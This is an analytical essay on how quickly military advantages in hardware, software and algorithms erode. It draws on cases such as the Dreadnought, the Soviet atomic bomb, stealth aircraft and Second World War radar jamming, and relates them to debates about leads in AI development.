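# How fast military advantages from software and algorithms erode compared with hardware advantages

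## What does it mean for a military advantage to erode?

A military advantage is an ability that one side has and its rival can neither match nor neutralise. It erodes as the rival learns to do either, which may take months or decades. Strategists have long asked how fast this happens to ships, aircraft and bombs, and many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) now depend on the same question. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which the country that first builds sufficiently advanced AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and keep it indefinitely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this belief the "durable lead assumption" and argues that AI advantages seem to erode much faster than talk of an arms race suggests. The dispute matters for policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI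 company Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. How much a country would risk by slowing down depends partly on how far ahead it is and how long its lead would last.

### What there is to copy

The word "technology" covers a fighter aircraft, the flight software inside it, a published algorithm and a file of numbers on a server. Each would cost a rival a different amount to acquire.

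Physical equipment is usually the most expensive to copy. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, gives the example of nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine nations have built a bomb, because enriched uranium and precision machinery are scarce and states can deny them to one another. Even a rival with the materials may lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. The best figures on the cost of copying come from civilian industry. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Mansfield reported on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, legal imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as developing the original and took about 70 per cent as long. For roughly one product in seven, copying was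 no cheaper than inventing, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that patents do not reveal. These were commercial products, so the averages may not apply to military equipment such as submarines.

The software file built into a piece of military equipment is easy to copy, but code written for one aircraft's radar, engines and control surfaces does little for a rival who has not built that aircraft. Software also performs a growing share of a fighter's functions. According to the National Research Council's *Critical Code* (2010), the share was 8 per cent for the F-4 in 1960, 45 per cent for the F-16 in 1982 and 80 per cent for the F-22 in 2000. A rival who writes its own version has to find its own mistakes. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military imitation, observe in War on the Rocks that even a modest rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines, or 5,900 per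 million, causes problems that are slow to fix when a jet's software runs to millions of lines. Meanwhile, the original owner can send improved code to aircraft already in service, which nobody can do with an airframe.

A competent reader can learn a method or algorithm from a written description. The American research organisation RAND (2024) notes that a model's architecture, the structure an AI model has before training begins, is so little information that an engineer can leave a company with it in their head, and many employees need to know it to do their jobs. The reader still needs the means to use it, or as Dotterrer puts it, "the recipe may be free" but every organisation needs its own kitchen. For AI, those means are data, skilled people and compute, the computing power (in practice mostly advanced chips) that developers need to train and run models.

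Files such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that make up the finished system, can also be stolen. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone who obtained either model's weights would have avoided that expense, along with the data collection and failed experiments. They would need only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run the model, which RAND then estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The main obstacle is getting access to the weights. Because they run to terabytes, a defender is more likely to notice their theft than to notice a researcher taking an idea to a new job. Methods therefore leak more easily than weights, but stolen weights give a rival far more of the finished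 system.

Stealing a model provides a complete copy, but not the skill to train the next one. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) describes an earlier Soviet case, in which stealing Western technology let Moscow spend less on its own research. In 1985, the CIA judged that the Soviets had little prospect of ending their reliance on stolen technology without falling further behind.

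### Four endings

A military advantage can end through imitation, countermeasures, disclosure or obsolescence. A rival imitates an ability by acquiring it through copying, theft, purchase or independent discovery. A countermeasure makes the ability less useful without matching it, as jamming does to a radio-guided weapon or a software patch does to a hacking tool. Brow, a US Air Force intelligence officer who studied early-warning radar, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft, concludes that once a state has demonstrated a new technology, its rivals will almost certainly look for a counter, which may be a cheap form of protection. Countering a weapon is a narrower problem than imitating it, because the defender has to survive the weapon but need not learn to build it.

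Disclosure ends an advantage that works only while the rival is unaware of it. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. But a capability cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about it. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe a trade-off between revealing such a capability for political gain and hiding it to protect its value in war. They argue that states reveal a capability more readily when it can potentially be duplicated and when it is doubtful that the adversary could respond with countermeasures. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that the choice is less stark, since a navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the missile's technical data secret. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state may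 also reveal a half-understood capability so that competitors waste money defending against it.

If a weapon does not depend on secrecy, disclosure only starts the other processes that erode its advantage. Rivals learn that such a weapon is possible, which is often very useful to an engineer deciding whether to try building one.

Obsolescence happens when an ability stops mattering because the world around it has changed. In a hypothetical scenario from an OpenAI paper, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had its first deployment, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that boat's service life. The advantage would erode without anyone copying the submarine. This case is close to a countermeasure, because better sensors would defeat the boat's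 ability to hide. It counts as obsolescence to the extent that the sensors came from general scientific progress rather than a programme aimed at that class of submarine.

These endings can come years apart because each requires different work by different people. Stealth aircraft, for example, return so little radar energy that defenders struggle to track them. Brow dates the end of the general American advantage to 2002, by which time China and Russia were developing layered defences meant to keep US forces at a distance. But Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, found China still struggling to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard, so the countermeasure came at least sixteen years before the copy. The order could easily reverse if a model's weights are stolen, because the thief has a complete copy that day, while defences against whatever the model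 can do may take much longer. Either way, the advantage lasts only until the first effective ending, and a forecaster who can estimate the yearly chance of each ending can combine them in one formula.

### Short advantages inside a long lead

A country can stay ahead even as each of its advantages erodes, if it keeps gaining new ones. The erosion of individual advantages therefore does not by itself determine how long a country's lead lasts.

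Suppose country A fields an improved version of its drone-control software every six months for ten years, and country B copies each version exactly six months after it appears. Each version gives A an advantage for only six months, but A always has a newer version than B. An analyst who measures how long each version's advantage lasts will report six months, while one who measures how long A stays ahead will report ten years.

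A's lead also depends on how often it releases advances. If A releases one every *s* months and B needs *c* months to copy it, A is ahead for a share *c*/*s* of the time, or all of the time when *s* is no larger than *c*. If B needs six months, A is ahead only half the time when it releases a new version every twelve months, and is normally two versions ahead when it releases one every three months. If A stops releasing new versions, B catches up six months after the last release, however long A has been ahead.

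Fixed copying times are a simplification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by absorbing what the leader has already worked out, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* every month. Absorption therefore slows as the gap closes. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*/*a* is the ratio of progress from absorption to progress from research at the time of the halt. When *u* is about 3.9, copying supplies some 80 per cent of the follower's progress, and a follower six months behind needs about twelve months to catch up. A follower that relied wholly on its own research would need only six, because its progress would not slow as the gap closed.

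Gan takes the six- and twelve-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions, not measurements. The qualitative result is more robust. A leader stays ahead if it keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower's own research, although the gap may shrink. If the leader advances more slowly than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, provided both programmes continue.

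AI so far resembles the invented example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, found that since 2023 every model at the frontier of its capabilities index had come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months. Forecasters disagree about what sustains such a lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American edge is having about nine times China's AI compute, which can keep producing new advances after old ones have spread. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five to one but puts China only three to six months behind, reasoning that the compute concentrated in a single project matters most and that American chips are divided among many companies.

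A long-lasting lead may also be less useful than it sounds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival with today's systems but not against one whose systems are only slightly behind. In the drone example, the side that stays ahead for ten years spends them facing an opponent whose software is only one season behind.

### When to start and stop the clock

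The measured duration of even a single advantage depends on the dates the analyst picks. Brow records that Christian Hülsmeyer built the first practical radar in Düsseldorf in 1904, but radar became famous for its use in the Battle of Britain in 1940. Counting from invention would add 36 years, during most of which nobody had a military advantage from radar, and would credit the start to Germany although the advantage went to Britain. Counting from fielding, when forces can use the technology, makes more sense, but fielding is often secret. First use in combat is easy to date but may come years after fielding.

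Stealth has the opposite trouble, with several defensible dates at both ends. Brow's account supplies four possible starts and two possible ends, which give these durations in years:

| Start of the advantage | Ending in 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft | Ending in 2002, Brow's date for anti-access defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1984: US officials confident of a technological lead | 15 | 18 |
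| 1988: US reveals the aircraft | 11 | 14 |
| 1989: first combat use, in Panama | 10 | 13 |
| 1991: first serious test, against Iraq | 8 | 11 |

The longest estimate of how long the American stealth advantage lasted is more than twice the shortest, even though the facts are not in dispute. Brow estimates nearly twenty years but admits that the end is hard to date. He uses 2002 as a proxy because an American think tank published its first public papers on anti-access strategies that year. An analyst who considered the advantage over only once rivals had imitated stealth would get more than thirty years. The estimate also depends on the rival, since Brow points out that the United States never used stealth against the Soviet air defences it was designed to beat, and that stealth still worked against weaker opponents after 2002.

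Mansfield's figures can also mislead. His imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's own applied research to the day its product goes on sale, so it leaves out any time the imitator waited before starting. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of ability and the follower reaching it. If a rival begins work two years after a product appears and needs three years, the imitation time is three years and the lag is five. Mansfield also found that competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years, but he counted those years from the original's introduction. They are therefore not directly comparable with the 70 per cent ratio, which is based on imitation time. Similarly, measuring an AI lag between public release dates leaves out any months in which a developer used a model privately before release.

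### Which cases get into the record

Schmid (2017) notes in *The Diffusion of Military Technology* that most empirical work on how military technology spreads consists of case studies, and that states often keep information about defence systems secret. Both affect which cases researchers can count. Brow's three cases, radar, the atomic bomb and stealth, are all physical technologies and among the most celebrated weapons programmes of the twentieth century. He calls them representative of technological innovation as a whole, but concedes in his conclusion that cyber tools take far less money and industry to reproduce. Historians also rarely write books about small improvements, such as a slightly better radio, that an opponent matched within months.

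Schmid tried to get around this problem with a large set of patents, and found no statistically significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread. This finding is a useful check on the assumption that military secrecy slows the spread of technology. But it does not measure how long an armed force keeps an advantage, because Schmid studied how far defence inventions feed into later inventions, and published patents contain only what their owners were willing to disclose.

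Secrecy distorts the record for software more than for aircraft. People can photograph a bomber on a runway, and it eventually flies in a war. A broken cipher or a way into a rival's network may work for decades without the public knowing, and outsiders mostly learn of it after it is detected, leaked or declassified. Short-lived advantages are therefore easier to observe than long-lived ones still in use, although a few famous, long-kept secrets create the opposite bias. Mansfield faced a milder version of this problem because 14 of the 48 products he studied had not yet been imitated. He included them by asking the innovating firms for detailed estimates. That method would not work for secret software advantages, because the number still in use is also secret.

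## How long did it take rivals to copy advanced weapons?

Rivals have taken from three years to more than thirty to copy technology that is hard to build. The table covers six cases. It dates machines by their entry into service and nuclear weapons by their first successful test.

| Technology | Leader | Imitator | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 |
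| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 |
| IBM System/360 computers | United States, 1965 | Soviet Union, about 1972 | 7 |
| Stealth combat aircraft | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 |
| Fighter of the F-22's generation | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 12 |

The last two rows end in the same year because China's J-20 was both the first stealth combat aircraft that a rival of the United States put into service and the first attempt to match the F-22. The later gaps are mostly longer. Copying may have become harder over the century, or the later imitators may have started from further behind or spent years on something else before they tried.

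### The Dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in December 1906, had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade and reacted slowly. According to Gilli and Gilli, the German navy had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept designing older types until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support, and had obstructed German research on turbines.

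Germany nevertheless commissioned its own equivalent, the *Nassau*, in October 1909. It still had piston engines, but by 1910 or 1911 German firms were making modern turbines, some of them better than the British ones. Gilli and Gilli estimate that the whole process took three to five years. Much of the technology came from German civilian industry. Six inches of Krupp armour stopped about as much as eight inches of British plate, and the chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British heavy shells and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit their targets. Hit rates also depend on training and visibility, so they are only rough evidence that the technology was equal.

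Britain lost its advantage in ship design within a few years, but it kept its lead at sea by building more ships. It had 28 dreadnought battleships at Jutland to Germany's 16.

### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, which came sooner than some American officials had forecast. Spies were part of the reason the Soviet Union caught up so quickly. Brow recounts that Soviet scientists learned of plutonium, the artificial element in the Nagasaki bomb, early in 1943 through Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the Allied programme. The rest of the world learned of it in August 1945. By January 1945 the Soviet Union also had at least two spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and their reports on the bombs' details helped Soviet designers avoid some of the wrong turns on which the Americans had spent time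 and money.

Spies could not supply the plutonium. A bomb needs several kilograms, which a state has to make by irradiating uranium in large reactors and then separating out the plutonium chemically. In 1940 the physicist Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, guessed that a bomb programme would cost about as much as the country's largest hydroelectric plant, which was too low by several orders of magnitude.

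Comparing the dates of the American and Soviet programmes gives a rough idea of what espionage could and could not speed up. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later, while the Soviets achieved theirs in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. The stolen design did not shorten this stage, because both countries spent most of it building reactors and chemical plants, and the Soviets were also short of uranium. Espionage helped by showing the Soviets which routes were worth pursuing and giving them a proven design. The comparison is crude, since the war had wrecked the Soviet Union and its programme might have taken longer without Fuchs. Brow thinks the Soviets would have built a bomb without spies, only later. In September 1945 the Los Alamos scientists had said much the same about any determined country, because the bomb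 involved no new fundamental principles.

Production continued to limit the Soviet arsenal after 1949. In 1960 the Soviets had 354 strategic warheads and the United States had 3,127. Brow still dates the end of the American advantage to 1949, because he thinks that once both sides could retaliate with nuclear weapons, a larger arsenal no longer gave either a usable edge. That judgement is easier to accept for 1960 than for 1949, when the Soviets had tested one device and had almost no weapons to deliver.

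Brow gives a gap of only nine months for the hydrogen bomb, from the American test of November 1952 to the Soviet test of August 1953. But the two devices had different designs. The American one used a fission bomb to compress a separate stage of fusion fuel, a method that lets designers make the explosion almost as large as they like. The Soviet one had layers of fusion fuel around a fission bomb, which limited its power. The Soviets did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955, three years after the Americans. However, the American device of 1952 was a refrigerated installation far too heavy to use as a weapon, while a bomber could have carried the Soviet device of 1953.

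By 1952 the Soviets already had the reactors, laboratories and experienced staff they had lacked in 1945. This is a simpler explanation for their hydrogen bomb than espionage, though Brow treats the bomb as further proof of what spying had achieved. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, also worked out much of the design themselves.

### Jet engines and computers

A country that could get hold of an early jet engine could easily copy it. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union its Nene, then among the most powerful jet engines in the world. Soviet engineers copied it, and by late 1950 MiG-15 fighters with engines derived from the Nene were fighting American jets over Korea.

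China has had far more trouble with modern turbofans, the engines that power today's fighters. It got access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s and later bought Russian ones, and Gilli and Gilli report that it spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on developing an engine for its combat aircraft. One of the new engines exploded on the ground in 2015. Chinese engines for the J-11, an unlicensed version of a Russian fighter, at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with 400 for the Russian original. The difficulty lies in precision and materials. A variation of a tenth of a millimetre between a rotating part and its surroundings can matter. The turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and a rival can measure a blade exactly without learning how to cast it.

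The Soviet copying of Western computers falls between these cases. IBM began delivering its System/360, a family of compatible machines, in 1965. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build a family that worked the same way, largely so that they could run the many programs already written for IBM's machines. Western export controls kept them from buying what they needed. The first Soviet models appeared in about 1972, after IBM had announced the System/360's successor, so the copy was a generation old when it arrived. Relying on IBM's software also tied Soviet computing to designs that IBM controlled.

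The Soviets had a similar problem with submarines. The Walker spy ring told them how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but Gilli and Gilli note that making such propellers required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets could make. In the early 1980s they illegally got the machines from the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and control computers for them from a Norwegian company.

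A 1985 CIA report quoted by Brow attributed the continuing Soviet need for Western technology to poor incentives, inflexible bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. If that is right, copying can keep a follower from falling further behind but does little to build the ability it needs to catch up.

### Brow's study, and stealth

To find out why some advantages outlast others, Brow compared his three cases on four variables:

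- political context, meaning the pattern of rivalry between states;
- scientific capacity, industry and resources;
- security, meaning how well a state kept the technology secret;
- systemic integration, meaning how well a state fitted the technology into its forces and strategy.

He estimates that radar gave an advantage of about nine months in 1940, the atomic bomb one of less than five years and stealth one of nearly twenty. He thinks integration and an unstable political context mattered most. He treats industrial capacity as a requirement for any serious competitor and thinks secrecy adds only a little time.

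The three durations measure different things. Germany's radar sets were technically better than Britain's, so the British advantage came from organisation and ended without any copying. China and Russia blunted stealth with countermeasures. Only the atomic case shows how long imitation takes, because the Soviets ended that monopoly by building their own bomb.

Brow's measure of industrial capacity also explains the results poorly. He uses the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages each state's share of the world's military personnel, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, total population and urban population. The United States scored 0.38 at the end of the Second World War and the Soviet Union scored 0.122 in 1946, yet the Soviets matched the American atomic bomb three years later. In the 1980s the Soviet Union scored 0.16 to 0.17, above the American 0.12 to 0.13,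 but fielded no stealth aircraft. Steel and population are evidently poor predictors of whether a country can build a particular advanced weapon.

The physics of stealth was available to everyone. The range *R* at which a radar detects an aircraft grows with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross section *σ*, a measure of how much energy it reflects:

*R* ∝ *σ*^(1/4)

Halving *σ* therefore cuts the detection range by only about 16 per cent. Cutting the range by 90 per cent requires reducing *σ* ten-thousandfold. Most designers of the early 1970s thought this out of reach and put little work into it. Lockheed's engineers then found that an aircraft made of flat panels could reflect most radar energy away from the receiver, and they wrote a computer program to calculate the cross section of such shapes. They drew on the mathematics of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, whose work American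 intelligence had translated in 1971. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, in The Diplomat, dates the original work to 1962.

The Soviets had the theory behind stealth aircraft first but did not use it. Brow thinks that they could have built such aircraft but chose to spend on air defence, which fitted their doctrine. American secrecy made that choice easier. Alan Brown, one of Lockheed's designers, said that the secrecy was partly meant to keep rivals from learning that anyone had solved the problem. Secrecy therefore deserves more weight than Brow's ranking gives it, at least for a technology that most experts believe is impossible.

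China and Russia closely watched the 1991 Gulf War, in which the F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 per cent of the attack sorties and struck nearly 40 per cent of the strategic targets. Brow argues that neither stealth nor the aircraft's precision-guided bombs would have achieved as much alone.

By Brow's end date, stealth stopped working freely against China in 2002, fifteen years before China commissioned its own stealth fighter, the J-20. The 34-year gap in the table overstates how long China took to copy stealth. The F-117 entered service in secret in 1983, but China began work on its own stealth fighter only in the late 1990s, about fourteen years later. That work took about twenty years, roughly as long as the United States spent on the F-22. Mansfield's commercial imitators, by comparison, needed about 70 per cent of the innovator's time.

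### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli argue that rising states no longer have an "advantage of backwardness" in the most complex weapons, though many scholars of international relations assume they do. Around 1900, they say, a rising state did have this advantage, because it could skip the leader's mistakes, copy what worked and save money.

The Gillis argue that an imitator gains an advantage only if it can use foreign know-how without first building a whole new industry, and only if that know-how reaches it. Growing complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and the number of ways in which parts can interfere with one another grows much faster than the number of parts. An imitator now needs what the Gillis call absorptive capacity, which includes laboratories,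 test ranges, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. Much of this is specific to weapons. Car makers could switch to aircraft and tanks in the First World War, but making cars does not teach a company how to build a stealth fighter, and a modern shipyard worker needs six to eight years to approach full productivity.

Much of the know-how is also tacit, and no single person holds all of it. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from the later project could carry away only a small part of it. Even the country that developed a technology can lose this knowledge. When the United States needed more of a classified material codenamed Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads, few records from the 1980s remained and almost none of the staff were still there. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.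 Having the weapon itself does not solve the problem either. Iran captured an American Sentinel drone in 2011 but appears to have copied only its frame, according to the Gillis in War on the Rocks.

Stealth is an extreme case because very small errors matter. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil an aircraft's low visibility to radar. A stealth aircraft reflects so little that a small flaw can greatly increase its radar cross section, and under the fourth-root law, a sixteenfold increase doubles the distance at which a radar can detect it.

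To test the argument, the Gillis compared Germany's imitation of the *Dreadnought* with China's imitation of the F-22. They chose China because it should have found copying easy if the usual view were right. Its defence spending rose by 920 per cent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's only doubled in the period they compared. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China obtained wreckage of the F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999. Yet China's J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22, with underpowered engines and a shape that is easier to detect from the side and rear. It was also not much cheaper. The Gillis cite a unit cost of $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for the F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, though those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent.

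The comparison is suggestive, but two cases cannot show that complexity made the difference. Germany in 1906 was already a leading industrial power with better armour steel than Britain's. China in the late 1990s had experience building only Soviet-designed fighters from the 1950s and 1960s. A country that starts decades behind will take longer to catch up whatever it is copying. The Gillis also cite evidence that avoids this problem, a 2017 US Air Force study on restarting production of the F-22. Even with full access to its own designs, the United States would have had to spend about $10 billion, a quarter of what it had paid for the original aircraft, only six years after production stopped. Much of that would have gone on tooling and suppliers, so it measures how quickly industrial capacity decays more than how hard it is to imitate a weapon.

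### The replies, and China since 2019

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2019), and the Gillis replied. Horowitz had long taken a different view of what makes military innovations spread. His adoption-capacity theory, which Brow also uses, holds that a state's ability to take up an innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much the armed forces have to reorganise. Gilli and Gilli quote him as thinking that specific technologies are not hard to copy. The two sides disagree about whether a rich and determined state that is willing to reorganise can count on getting the hardware. Horowitz's theory suggests that it usually can. The Gillis answer that money cannot buy experience, and that the Soviet Union's failure to keep up from the late 1970s was not due to a lack of will.

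Robert Farley, another scholar of military affairs, objected that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that second place can be worth little, because small defects are enough to expose an aircraft to radar, and radars keep improving. They conceded that a weaker side can compensate with electronic warfare and clever tactics, as Serbia did in 1999.

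That reply uses equality with the best American fighter as its standard, which is right for judging whether China has copied the F-22. But a less stealthy aircraft could still threaten the tankers and radar planes that American fighters depend on over the Pacific, and a planner worried about those planes would have dated the threat from 2017.

China's progress since then has partly weakened the Gillis' case. In 2018 three of the four J-20s at China's main air show flew with Russian engines, which the Gillis took as a sign that the Chinese ones were unreliable. By 2021 new J-20s were flying with Chinese engines, although these were improved versions of an older design and not the more powerful engine planned for the aircraft. China showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024. In September 2025 its state media released film of the naval version taking off by catapult from the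 aircraft carrier *Fujian*, about ten years after the American F-35 entered service. So the engine trouble that looked intractable in 2019 delayed the J-20 but did not stop it. But more than fifteen years after the F-22 entered service, China was still working on an engine to match the F-22's original one.

Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) accepts that Chinese and Russian engineers have designed airframes with a low radar cross section, which outsiders can measure. But it argues that neither country can check whether its aircraft would evade American sensors, or whether its radars would detect American aircraft, while the United States can practise against its own proven designs. The point about testing is a good one, but it also applies to the United States to some extent, since no American stealth aircraft has yet faced China's air defences in war.

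A June 2026 US Air Force analysis, described in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), found a different weakness. Major Derek Ecklebe wrote that Chinese assessments of American stealth are often wrong about the technology and about how the aircraft are used. In his account, China sees advanced technology as the foundation of American success, when the key was using stealth as one part of an integrated air campaign. The US Air Force has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion agrees with Brow's 2017 findings on integration and with Horowitz's emphasis on organisation. If it is correct, China could match the aircraft and still lack the integration that made them so effective in 1991.

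### Software inside the hardware

The Gillis count software engineering among the hardest parts of copying a modern fighter, so their evidence does not support the conclusion that hardware resists copying and software does not. By their figures, the F-22 had 1.7 million lines of code and the F-35 has 5.6 million. They attribute most of the delays in advanced weapons to software.

Stealth aircraft depended on software from the beginning. The F-117's flat panels made it so unstable that it could not fly, or even taxi straight, without a computer making constant small corrections. Dozens of people had worked on computer-assisted flight control for more than twenty years before Lockheed adapted it to the F-117. A Chinese engineer examining the wreck of the F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999 could have measured its panels, but would have learned much less about how the control software worked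 or why it was designed that way.

China's experience suggests that this is still a barrier. The Gillis blame flight-control software for several fatal accidents involving the J-15, a carrier fighter copied from a Russian design. They also suggest that weak software may explain why the J-20 has canards, small wings ahead of the main ones that help to stabilise an aircraft but make it easier to see on radar.

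The Gillis have the least evidence about the most complex software. Little is publicly known about how well the J-20's computers combine data from its sensors, so the Gillis infer from reported trouble with flight-control software, which is easier to write, that China must also be behind on the rest. They may be right, but a country can be weak in one kind of programming and strong in another, and China's software industry has grown a great deal since the J-20 was designed. The Gillis expect armed forces to have the same difficulty with AI, because fitting it into weapons will take investment across many disciplines and much trial and error.

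## How quickly were radar and precision-guided weapons countered?

Rivals have usually countered radar and precision-guided weapons within months, well before managing to copy them. These devices depend on signals that cross open air, where an enemy can detect them, jam them or send false ones. Countering them is easier than building a stealth fighter, which took China about twenty years. The best-documented case is the Second World War contest between Britain and Germany, because historians can compare what each side thought it was achieving with what the other side noticed.

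### How radar works

A radar sends out pulses of radio energy and times the echoes. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so an echo that returns after 100 millionths of a second comes from an object 15 kilometres away. The radar needs a narrow beam to find the object's direction accurately. An aerial of width *D* transmitting at wavelength *λ* produces a beam roughly *λ*/*D* radians wide. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a 70-centimetre aerial gives a beam of about 8 degrees. At a wavelength of 1.5 metres, the aerial would have to be more than 10 metres wide to produce as narrow a beam, which is impractical on an aircraft.

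Physics also helps the target. The energy of a pulse of power *P* thins out with the square of the distance *R* on its way to the target, and the echo thins out again on its way back:

signal at the target ∝ *P*/*R*²

echo at the radar ∝ *P*/*R*⁴

A submarine with a suitable receiver can often detect a radar before the radar detects the submarine, because the radar's signal must travel to the submarine and back. A jammer has the same advantage, because its signal travels only one way. But both the receiver and the jammer must work at the radar's wavelength, so much of the contest consisted of discovering the enemy's wavelength and changing one's own.

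### Chain Home

Britain started building Chain Home, its line of coastal radar stations, after trials in 1935. By 1940 the stations could detect aircraft about a hundred miles out to sea. The equipment was crude, with a wavelength of 12 metres, but Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding made up for this with the command system he built around it. The stations telephoned their reports to a central room, where staff combined them and passed them to controllers, who directed the fighters by radio. This let Dowding keep his fighters on the ground until a raid approached. Brow cites an estimate that all the radar sets Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost only about as much as one battleship.

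Germany had several chances to counter Britain's radar network. In the summer of 1939 it sent a Zeppelin to listen for British radar, but its receivers covered the short wavelengths that German radars used. German listeners did report the 12-metre signals, but General Martini, who ran the Luftwaffe's signals service, could not believe anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. A Luftwaffe intelligence survey of July 1940 left out the radar network altogether. In August German bombers put one station out of action, but Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, doubted such attacks were useful and soon ended them.

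The British advantage therefore lasted through 1940, the nine months that Brow credits it with. Germany took longer to build a comparable system. Its line of radar-controlled night-fighter zones matured only in 1942, when night fighters began to carry their own radar, according to *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay by O'Dell, a serving RAF officer.

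### The bombing beams

Germany had put more effort into using radio for attack. Its Knickebein system sent out two overlapping beams, one carrying Morse dots and the other dashes. A pilot in the narrow overlap heard a steady note. A beam from a second transmitter crossed this overlap where he was to drop his bombs. Most German bombers already carried the receiver, because they used it to land in bad weather.

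R. V. Jones, a physicist in British intelligence, worked out from prisoners' remarks, captured equipment and an intercepted message that Knickebein was a radio beam. An expert on radio waves objected that such a beam could not bend far enough around the earth to reach England. Churchill ordered a search anyway, and on 21 June 1940 an aircraft found a beam less than half a mile wide. It passed over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines, according to *The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history. The first jammers were converted hospital heat-treatment machines. A jamming unit, No. 80 Wing, was ready two months after the discovery, just before the main night bombing began in September.

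The next system, X-Gerät, worked at higher frequencies and was more accurate, but only one German unit could use it. That unit led the raid on Coventry on 14 November by marking the city with fires. The British already had a jammer in place, but it sent its dashes at Knickebein's audio tone of 1,500 hertz instead of X-Gerät's 2,000, so filters in the German receivers removed the jamming. The British found the mistake after examining a receiver from a crashed bomber. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones dated effective jamming to January 1941. He added that a third system, Y-Gerät, failed on the first night the Germans relied on it. An anonymous letter from a German source in 1939 had described how Y-Gerät measured range, which gave the British months of warning.

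Alfred Price, a historian of electronic warfare, once believed this account. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), he reports asking half a dozen former radio operators of the X-Gerät unit about British jamming, which none of them remembered. The officer who had set up the beams explained that the Germans turned on decoy beams early, for the British to jam, and the real ones only minutes before the bombers arrived. Price found only four nights of effective jamming in the unit's raid reports. He attributes the destruction of Coventry to a full moon, weak defences and old timber buildings, and the unit's later failures largely to worse conditions and too few aircraft.

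Price also thinks that the Knickebein jammers were too weak to hide the beams, which German crews could usually hear through the noise. The jamming proved that the British knew where the beams were, so the crews stopped flying along them over England for fear that night fighters would be waiting. His evidence is a reason for caution about all the dates in this account, because a defender's records show when the defender believed a countermeasure had begun to work, which may not be when it did.

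### Hunting submarines

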